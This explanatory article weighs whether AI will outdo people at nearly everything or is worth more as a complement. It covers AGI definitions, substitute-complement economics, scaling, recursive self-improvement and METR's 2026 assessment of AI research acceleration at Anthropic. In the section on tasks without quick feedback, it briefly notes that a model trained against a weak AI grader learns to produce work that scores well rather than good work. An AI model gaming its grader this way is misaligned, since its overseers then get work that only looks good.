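# Will AI surpass people at nearly everything, or is it worth more where people cannot perceive?

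## General AI, substitutes and complements

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as reading an X-ray, proving a theorem or holding a conversation. For decades, nearly every working system did only one such task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, although researchers and companies dispute almost every part of that definition.

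People often treat two views of AI's future as rivals, and both are older than most of the technology. One is that general AI will come to outdo people at nearly every task. The other is that AI is worth more as a complement to people than as a copy of them, above all where it handles signals that no human sense picks up, more variables than anyone can keep in mind, or ideas that nobody would have thought of.

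### Two ambitions

The mathematician Alan Turing gave the first ambition its best-known form. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he thought that studying how people use the word "think" could not settle whether machines can think, since that would amount to an opinion poll. He proposed a game instead, in which a machine does well if its answers to questions pass for a person's. Five years later, the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College and gave the field its name. They started from the conjecture that a machine can simulate any feature of intelligence that somebody can describe precisely enough.

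AI researchers continued to measure machines against people. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) traces this standard through the field's landmark projects, including a 1961 report by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon whose title describes a program that simulates human thought. Its most explicit example is Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer who wanted machines able to do every job that people do for pay. Nilsson called this "strong AI" and contrasted it with "weak AI", which helps people. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) finds it unsurprising, given those labels, that strong AI attracted the brightest researchers.

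In 1960, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set out the ambition of making computers complement people in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He pictured people setting the goals, framing the hypotheses and judging the results, while computers did the routine work that takes up a researcher's day. Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart aimed to increase a person's capacity to understand and solve complex problems. He treated the computer as one part of a system that also included language, method and training.

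Licklider thought it quite possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does. He wanted people and machines to work as partners until then, however long that took.

### A forecast, a claim about value and a choice

Licklider was answering more than one question, so his position is consistent even though it can sound contradictory. Whether AI will exceed people at nearly everything is a question of forecasting. Where AI is worth most is a question of value, about what the world gains from one use of AI rather than another. What laboratories, firms and governments should build is a choice that depends on the answers to both questions, as well as on who gets the gains, what could go wrong and what is morally acceptable.

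Some arguments against full automation or human-like AI don't depend on whether it is feasible or would produce the most wealth. Brynjolfsson grants that a fully automated economy could in principle share its riches widely, but he warns against it because people whose work nobody needs would have little power to stop others from changing the terms. Someone could accept this argument and still believe that full automation would produce the most wealth. Brynjolfsson doesn't believe that either, but he argues against it separately. Dietrich and colleagues object to building human-like AI partly because a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer, so putting it to work would amount to slavery. Their objection would stand even if such machines were feasible and enormously profitable.

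One can expect AI to surpass people at nearly everything and still prefer AI that complements them, though people most often overlook this combination. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* is a current example. OpenAI expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. It also says the human role becomes more important as AI becomes more capable, because somebody has to set the direction and decide what is worth doing.

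| | Prefers AI that takes over people's work | Prefers AI that adds to people's work |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects AI to exceed people at nearly everything** | Nilsson, as a research goal | Licklider in 1960; OpenAI in its public statements |
| **Doubts it** | Someone who thinks AI will stay patchy but wants it to take over dull or dangerous jobs | Dietrich and colleagues, who expect any feasible AGI to be a system with people in it |

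The placements are rough. Nilsson wrote about most paid tasks, which is less than nearly everything. OpenAI has a commercial reason to tell customers that they will matter more, so its statement shows that the position can be held but is hardly evidence that it is right. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, takes a similar position in *Our principles* (2026), which keeps AGI as the mission and makes "empowerment" of users one of five principles. How a given product is used will show whether it adds to people's work or takes it over.

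### How the meaning of AGI changes the forecast

Whether AI will exceed people at nearly everything depends on what counts. The standard could be matching people or beating them, at most tasks or at all of them. It could include physical work or leave it out, and it could require that a system already be able to do the tasks or only that it can learn them. Three widely used definitions differ on these points.

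OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Matching people would not meet this definition, but "most" allows for many jobs at which people remain better, and "economically valuable" arguably excludes much of what people do unpaid, such as bringing up their own children. The Charter has no rule about physical labour, so how hard the definition is to meet depends on the economy. In a country that earns most of its income from office work, AI could meet it without doing any physical work. The definition also concerns performance, so a system that could learn any job but had not yet learned most of them would not qualify.

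OpenAI's Charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The article's headline describes Altman's April 2026 principles as less about AGI and more about power. Altman still writes that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but he does not repeat the Charter's definition of AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a single person. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and weights each at 10%. A system that passes every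 test scores 100% and counts as AGI.

On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The profile was jagged, meaning far above human level at some things and below it at others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory would function like a person with amnesia. They also admit that the equal weights are one reasonable choice among many.

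This bar is lower than OpenAI's in one respect, because it compares AI with what educated people can commonly do, not with the pooled skill of all specialists. A system could therefore score 100% and still be worse than an accountant at accountancy. The bar is higher in another respect, because a system could beat specialists at a great deal of paid work and still fail because it lacked a memory. Physical skill is not counted. For stronger systems, Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, and "Replacement AI" to mean AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, so well and so cheaply that human labour becomes economically obsolete.

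High-level machine intelligence, the third definition, is the strictest. It comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016 and was first reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to leave aside tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what firms would adopt. The questionnaire printed in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) uses the same label much more loosely, for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Anyone who compares forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence" has to check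 which definition the respondents were given.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 when machines could outperform people, and the forecasts differed greatly with the wording of the question. One group of 1,714 estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another 774 answers concerned when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and there the 50% date was 2116. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so the second milestone should come at about the same time as the first, or earlier. The gap of almost seventy years is a reason not to treat either date as a settled expert view. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. They suggest, among other things, that the word "occupation" may bring physical work to mind, or that some respondents were thinking of adoption despite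 the instructions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey's latest round, shows a similar gap in answers collected at the end of 2024, with dates of 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions of AGI by whether they concern what a system can do or what it can learn. It also sorts them by scope, from anything at all to the important things that humans can do. One system might do a thousand jobs on release but never learn another, while a second starts with ten and masters any new one in a week. The first would score far higher on a test of performance, but over a working life most people would rather have the second. The paper puts learning at the centre of the goal it proposes in place of AGI.

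Generality is also separate from skill. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser illustrates this with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text), which were general but barely articulate. He reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who uses the term to mean generality, thinks AGI arrived years ago. Other researchers deny that it exists yet, while OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its newest model might be AGI or close to it. Their disagreement may be more about what “AGI” means than about what the machines can do.

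All three definitions use human work or human ability as the standard. A system could meet any of them without being able to find patterns that people cannot, and a system that only found such patterns would meet none of them. The forecast that AI will surpass people is mainly about tasks people already do, while the claim that AI is worth more beyond human perception is largely about tasks they don't do, so evidence for one may not affect the other.

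### Substitutes and complements

Economists call AI a complement to human work if more AI raises the value that one extra hour of that work adds to what a firm or an economy produces, and a substitute if more AI lowers it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of a complement, which is anything that goes well with something else.

Let *H* be hours of human work, *A* the amount of AI and *Y* the value of the output. AI is a complement where ∂²*Y*/∂*H*∂*A* is positive and a substitute where it is negative. As a toy example, suppose *Y* = √(*H* + *A*), so that people and AI do the same thing and only the total counts. With 100 hours of human work and no AI, one more hour adds about 0.05. With 300 units of AI, it adds about 0.025, half as much. Now suppose *Y* = √(*H* × *A*), so that neither produces anything without the other. Then four times as much AI doubles what the extra hour adds.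 Output rises with more AI in both cases, so growth alone does not show whether AI is a substitute or a complement.

Brynjolfsson's example of a complement is the bulldozer. An employer will pay much more for a worker who drives one than for a worker with a shovel. Robots are a substitute in one of his thought experiments, where a bookshop owner replaces all the cashiers with them. An extra hour from a human cashier then adds next to nothing, because a robot would have rung up the same sales.

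Whether a machine is a substitute or a complement depends on the kind of work. A bulldozer makes its driver more valuable and workers with shovels less valuable. It also depends on demand, not just on the hours saved. Brynjolfsson points out that jet engines let each pilot cover vastly more passenger miles per hour, yet the number of pilots grew because demand for air travel rose so much. If demand had stayed flat, the same engines would have left airlines with too many pilots.

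The related terms "automation" and "augmentation" describe what people do with AI rather than what happens to the value of work. Automating a task means having AI do it in place of a person, while augmenting means using AI so that a person can do more, or something new. Brynjolfsson expects automation to generally lower the value of workers' contributions and augmentation to generally raise it. This can only be a tendency, because jobs consist of many tasks. He notes that an AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist while leaving untouched the other twenty-six tasks that a standard American catalogue of occupations lists for the job, such as comforting a worried patient or agreeing on a care plan with other doctors. If hospitals respond to cheaper readings by screening more women, and a doctor has to follow up each abnormal scan, automating that one task could make a radiologist's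 hour worth more. It could just as well make her hour worth less if hospitals paid her mostly to read scans.

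## Why AI might outdo people at nearly everything

People who expect AI to outdo humans at nearly everything rely on four premises:

1. Brains are physical systems that produce general ability, so a machine can have general ability too, and nothing marks the human level as a ceiling.
2. Machines have advantages that brains lack, such as speed, exact copying, shared learning, larger memories and extra sensors.
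3. General learning methods get better as they use more computing power, and what they learn on some tasks carries over to others.
4. AI can speed up AI research, so each improvement helps to bring about the next.

The case depends most on the premise about learning. The argument from the brain establishes only that general machine ability is possible, not when anyone will achieve it. Speed and copying multiply whatever ability a machine already has, so they add little on a task it can't do at all. Faster AI research matters only if it produces methods that work on tasks people still do better.

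### The argument from the brain

Anyone who thinks a machine can't have general ability has to say what a brain does that a machine can't. A brain consists of cells that obey the same physics as everything else. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes a widely accepted conjecture that a computer could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. If the conjecture holds, a large enough computer could do whatever a brain does.

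Human ability doesn't look like a natural limit for AI. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy in food, but a data centre doesn't. Machines are already far better than people in some narrow fields. AlphaGo beat the best players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist could by eye.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind also make the point in theoretical terms. They use the Legg-Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence that averages a system's performance over every task a computer could set, with more weight on simpler tasks. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run exactly but that better and better machines could approximate. People score somewhere below AIXI, and their level has no special status in the theory.

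None of this establishes when AI might outdo people or how much it would cost. For thousands of years, people could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but they didn't know how to build an aeroplane. Brains may also use less energy than computers for the same work, since Genewein and colleagues grant that analogue computation could in principle be more efficient than digital. If so, a machine could match a person's abilities and still be too expensive to use.

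### What machines have that brains lack

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. AI can take in and put out information faster; current language models can read several books in seconds. It can think faster, either by running each step more quickly or by running many at once. Its working memory can be far larger. It can move between computers. Engineers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Many copies can pool their experience, sometimes by directly averaging the changes each one undergoes as it learns.

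The biggest difference between AI and people is probably that AI can be copied. A hospital may spend fifteen years training one superb surgeon, who will eventually retire, while a company that trains a superb AI model can run as many copies as its computers allow and restore any of them from a backup. An AI system could also attach itself to sensors and machinery that no human body has. People who prefer AI as a complement to humans value this possibility too, but for a different reason.

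From these advantages, Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI), which might come after AGI, by comparison with a large organisation. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. Their AGI only has to match a median person on most cognitive tasks, but even an AGI at that level would have the benefits of copying and speed from the start.

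The benefit of copying an AI depends on the task, though. If a thousand copies attempt a proof and one succeeds, a proof-checking program can pick out the correct proof. But if they each write a plan for reviving a town's high street, someone still has to work out which plan is good, and the copies may share the same blind spots. Sharing experience also has limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that a recording of someone else's decisions can leave out causal information that a learner needs to decide well.

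Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by N. Lawrence that one of AI's advantages, its higher bandwidth, could be a disadvantage. People can take in and express very little information compared with what their brains process, which forces them to build compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. A machine without this bottleneck may never need those abstractions, so it may never form them or may form very different ones. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of ours, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

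### Learning methods and computing power

The best-known statement of the premise about learning is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build human knowledge into their programs. In each field, general methods that relied on search or learning eventually overtook those programs as computers got cheaper. The lesson was bitter because researchers had put years of their own expertise into the programs that lost.

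Current AI models get their abilities from two such general methods. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. After a bad prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model in a way that would have made the prediction better. Learning some chemistry makes it easier to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, so the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason without anyone programming them in. Pretraining alone mostly teaches a model what people have already written.

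Reinforcement learning can in principle take a model past the best human, because nobody has to demonstrate a solution. The model attempts the same problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the steps that led to correct results more likely. The model can therefore find methods that no person taught it. This requires a way to tell good results from bad ones quickly and many thousands of times over, which is possible for code with tests and mathematics with definite answers.

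Computing power has grown quickly enough to supply both methods. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment grows to about 2.5 times its previous level, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ten more years at that tenfold rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

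Investment surely can't keep growing 2.5 times a year for a decade, because spending would reach about 9,500 times today's level, far more than the world economy could pay for. But Genewein and colleagues' more modest claim doesn't depend on that growth. They estimate that cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year, so a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This matters for forecasts about high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to be cheaper than workers as well as better. Genewein and colleagues add that more advanced systems might need much more computing, which would reduce the savings.

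It is harder to say how much the extra computing will improve AI's abilities. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold yearly growth in compute produces one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes, and anything in between, possible. They also think the current approach could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

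Sutton's examples are all problems with a clear score, which makes them weaker evidence about tasks in general. A chess game ends in a win, loss or draw, and a speech recogniser's output can be checked against a transcript. The bitter lesson is well supported for such problems, but extending it to nearly everything means assuming that ability learned on scored problems carries over to other tasks.

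### When AI research feeds itself

AI that helps with AI research could bring the next model sooner, and that model could help more. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. A weaker feedback loop can run long before AI reaches that point, with people still in charge.

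Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the research a company gets done per month, but each new doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes fifteen months and the third almost nineteen, even though AI is helping more all the time.

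Suppose AI's ability is *S*, the pace of research rises as *S*ᵃ, and the research needed for a given proportional gain rises as *S*ᵇ. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. If *a* is greater than *b*, growth keeps accelerating. If they are equal, growth is steady and exponential, and if *b* is greater, it slows. In the accelerating case, *S* would mathematically reach infinity in a finite time, which is where the term "singularity" comes from. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to reach limits well before that and follow an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where the curve would bend for AI research.

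#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the loop comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys, and held about fifteen interviews. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

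METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. That score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

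The figure depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's range across different analyses as 1.1 to 2.9, and its estimate with every developer's models included as only 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

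METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train the models, was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to twelve times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and faster work by one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

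Code output is a somewhat firmer measure of individual productivity. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code as in earlier years. In a note giving his own opinion, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure how much a researcher's total output has grown. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, he finds that output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer or sloppier code than people did.

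Outsiders can check little of the case for the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The dilemma is real, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. The claim that Anthropic's scores are rising faster is better supported than the claim about why.

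#### How much of the speed-up money could explain

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano replied that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Naam reports their finding in *The Real World vs the Graphs* and adds that it leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes similar doubts among researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those researchers work for Anthropic's competitors, but that doesn't make the point about spending wrong.

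METR's finding on training compute does not rule this reply out, because a company also uses computing to test ideas, most of which never reach a finished model. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments. Once he counts that extra computing as a separate cause, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

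He illustrates this with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power used for research. If AI doubles the effective labour and computing power stays the same, progress is only about 1.46 times as fast, whereas doubling both would double the pace.

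If the company bought the computing because of AI, it seems fair to give AI credit for both. But the feedback loop still depends heavily on whether computing keeps growing. Take the earlier example, in which each doubling of ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If computing keeps pace, the doublings come faster and faster. If computing is held fixed, research speeds up by only 1.46 times per doubling, so each doubling takes slightly longer than the one before. The loop would then depend on chips, electricity and investors' money, none of which AI can copy.

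METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, in computing or anything else, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in the conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of speed could be the early stage of a runaway loop, or it could come from a very good tool that makes researchers twice as fast and then brings no further gains. METR heard that AI still speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

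### Tasks without quick feedback

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the whole case confidently in November 2026. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang starts from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in a well-known American school mathematics competition. He argues that those problems demand more raw intellect than most professionals use in their daily work, so intelligence stopped being the main obstacle at that point. Over the next two years, models gained enough practical knowledge and context to become good at coding, cybersecurity and longer independent tasks. Now that a mathematician claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, though others are still checking the proof, Wang concludes that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He thinks AI research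 is clearly easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so AI will automate that research too.

AI's progress spread quickly from competition mathematics to coding and cybersecurity, which is evidence that ability in one field carries over to others. But Wang ranks tasks by how hard people find them, and that ranking is a poor guide to AI, which can do some tasks people find hard and fail at others they find easy. The successes he cites are also all in fields where results are relatively easy to check. He leaves "experimentation" for last, but it is a large task. In medicine, it can mean giving patients a drug and waiting five years to see how many survive.

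Wang also expects AI to surpass people, but he does not treat this as a reason to hand society over to AI. He says the industry should build technology that gives people more agency.

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) compares a language model with a student. Until the end of an undergraduate degree, a student mostly learns what others have already found out, but a scientist or inventor has to collect new observations from the world. If AI has to do the same to keep improving, progress should slow, because experiments take time. The post adds that no slowdown had appeared by late 2025, even as models began to act more independently.

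METR's measurements can't settle the question because they cover tasks where feedback is quick. METR warned, according to AP, that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones. Naam argues that this difference is already visible in AI companies' own work. He estimates that models reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, a small fraction of what benchmark trends would suggest. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. These estimates suggest that benchmark gains don't carry over in full, but they may still carry over in part.

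AI might be able to learn from tasks that lack an automatic checker. A language model can grade an essay or a business plan, but if it grades poorly, the model being trained learns to produce work that scores well, which may not be good work. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems could also train on experience they generate for themselves, in simulations and in the real world. A simulation is useful to the extent that people already understand what it simulates, and they understand robot arms better than elections.

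The boldest answer is that AI's skills only have to carry over to AI research, not to everything. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation expressing the hope that automated AI engineers would then solve all the remaining problems, including robotics. AI research is a promising place to start, because many of its experiments run on computers and return a score within hours or days. But if the automated researchers invented a method for learning from outcomes that take years to arrive, they could quickly test it only on old records, where the outcomes are known. To find out whether it works on new decisions, they would have to wait for the results, just as human researchers would.

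## Why AI might not become that general

Sceptics doubt general AI for different reasons. Some think "general intelligence" is a confused target because people don't have it either. Others argue that no machine could learn human-like behaviour from data in a feasible time, that human skill depends on having a body and a social life, or that the world would hold AI back even if its abilities kept growing. Someone who accepts one of these objections may well reject the others. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and Turing Award winner, is the best-known critic of the idea of general intelligence, yet he has co-written a paper in favour of making AI better than people at any human task.

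### Whether people are general

In late 2025, LeCun argued on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion".

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that people call themselves general for two reasons, both of them circular. The first is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a journey, crossing rough ground and following an abstract argument. The second is that a person can train for almost any occupation, from medicine to plumbing. Both reasons are circular because they measure breadth by the range of things people can do. Evolution fitted people to survive in the physical world, which would explain Moravec's paradox,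 the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He is about as good at chess as training can make a human, yet it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun attributes this to people having too little speed and memory to explore the branching tree of moves and replies that strong play requires. If each position offers thirty moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 810,000 lines of play.

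Goldfeder and colleagues think that most human limits go unnoticed, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Chess is an exception, because people learn they are bad at it when machines beat them. The number of possible tasks is enormous. Suppose a task is to sort cases into two groups, and a hundred yes-or-no facts describe each case, so there are about 10³⁰ possible cases. Most ways of sorting them follow no pattern, so storing one requires listing all 10³⁰ answers, and no brain or computer could hold that list. Nothing built from finite parts can therefore be universal, but this doesn't settle how much broader than people a machine could be.

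### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result with two main versions. One is about learning from examples and the other about optimisation, the search for the best of many options. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists them separately.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the optimisation version in 1997. Let *f* be a function that gives each of a finite set of options one of a finite set of scores. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be two search methods that never try the same option twice, and let *d* be the list of scores that a method has found after *m* tries. Then, for every possible list *d*,

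Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. If all functions count equally, the two methods are equally likely to find any given list of scores. The cleverest search method then does no better on average than trying the options in alphabetical order.

The learning version works the same way. Suppose there are 1,024 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a learner has seen the answers to 1,000. There are 16,777,216 ways to fill in the other 24. If all are equally likely, every learning method gets 12 of the 24 right on average, including one that finds the pattern in the first 1,000 and predicts the opposite.

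Expecting patterns not to continue is a bad way to learn about the real world, where some problems are more likely to arise than others. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, sentences follow grammar, and dropped cups fall. A learning method can exploit such regularities if it has suitable built-in assumptions, which researchers call inductive biases. Nearly all the functions in the theorem's average are patternless noise that nobody would want to predict. The theorem therefore allows one method to be the best available at every task people care about, as long as it does worse on some of the noise. The theorem also does not apply to the Legg-Hutter score, which gives simpler tasks more weight.

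Goldfeder and colleagues state the theorem more loosely, saying that no general-purpose method works best for every problem. They argue separately that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. The energy argument is a good reason not to define AGI as mastery of everything a computer could compute. It is a much weaker objection to AGI as most companies and researchers use the term, because they mean a large but finite range of human work.

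### Interference between tasks

The paper's more practical argument is that learning one task can make an AI system worse at another. When one neural network trains on two tasks, training adjusts the same internal numbers to reduce errors on both. If the tasks need opposite adjustments, progress on one undoes progress on the other, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist. They cite AlphaFold, whose designers chose its training and structure solely for predicting protein shapes.

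They also say they accept Sutton's bitter lesson. They argue that a protein system may need less and less human knowledge about proteins as computing power grows, but that it still benefits from working only on proteins.

But training on several tasks can also help when the tasks share some underlying structure. Goldfeder and colleagues concede this, and also that a broad system might match the specialists if it specialises internally. Some large models already do this by sending each input to a particular subset of their parameters. A customer who used such a system for both proteins and laundry would have no reason to care that different parts did the two jobs. Interference makes general systems more expensive to build, and a firm with only one job to do may well prefer a specialist, but this doesn't show that a general system is impossible.

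### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but for him generality is about what a system could learn. He describes brains and today's large AI models as approximate versions of the Turing machine, an abstract computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. As for Carlsen, Hassabis finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

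Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they aren't confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, limits on memory, time and attention mean it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't establish that people are generally intelligent, since a home computer from 1980 was an approximate Turing machine too and nobody would call it intelligent. His point about invention is stronger. People who can't search millions of chess positions in their heads have written programs that can, so people can achieve far more than they can do unaided. Goldfeder and colleagues take "general" to mean good at every possible problem, a standard no physical machine could meet. They are right that people aren't general in that sense, but AI companies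 could stop using the word without changing their plans.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. They define SAI as intelligence that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They leave open who decides what is useful. They measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills, but a system that learns quickly and then stops at a mediocre level would score well without being SAI.

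This goal is at least as ambitious as the one it replaces. Hendrycks and colleagues require AGI only to match a well-educated adult, whereas SAI must be able to beat the best accountant at accountancy and the best surgeon at surgery once it has learned those jobs. The paper therefore disputes what form future AI will take much more than how capable it will become. It predicts specialists that each learn their own field quickly, while others predict one system that does everything. A surgeon could still lose her job to an AI that specialises in surgery.

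The paper disagrees with much of the industry about how to get there. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token builds on the ones before it. The paper cites a 2024 lecture in which LeCun gave the chance of a correct answer as (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *n* is the number of steps. With a 1% chance of error, a model would complete 100 steps correctly 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps less than 0.005% of the time. But the formula assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. If it repaired nine out of ten mistakes, it would complete 1,000 steps correctly 37% of the time.

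Goldfeder and colleagues put more hope in world models. A world model learns a compact description of a situation and predicts how it will change, so a system can simulate actions before taking them. For example, it would predict where a falling cup will land without predicting every pixel of a video of the fall.

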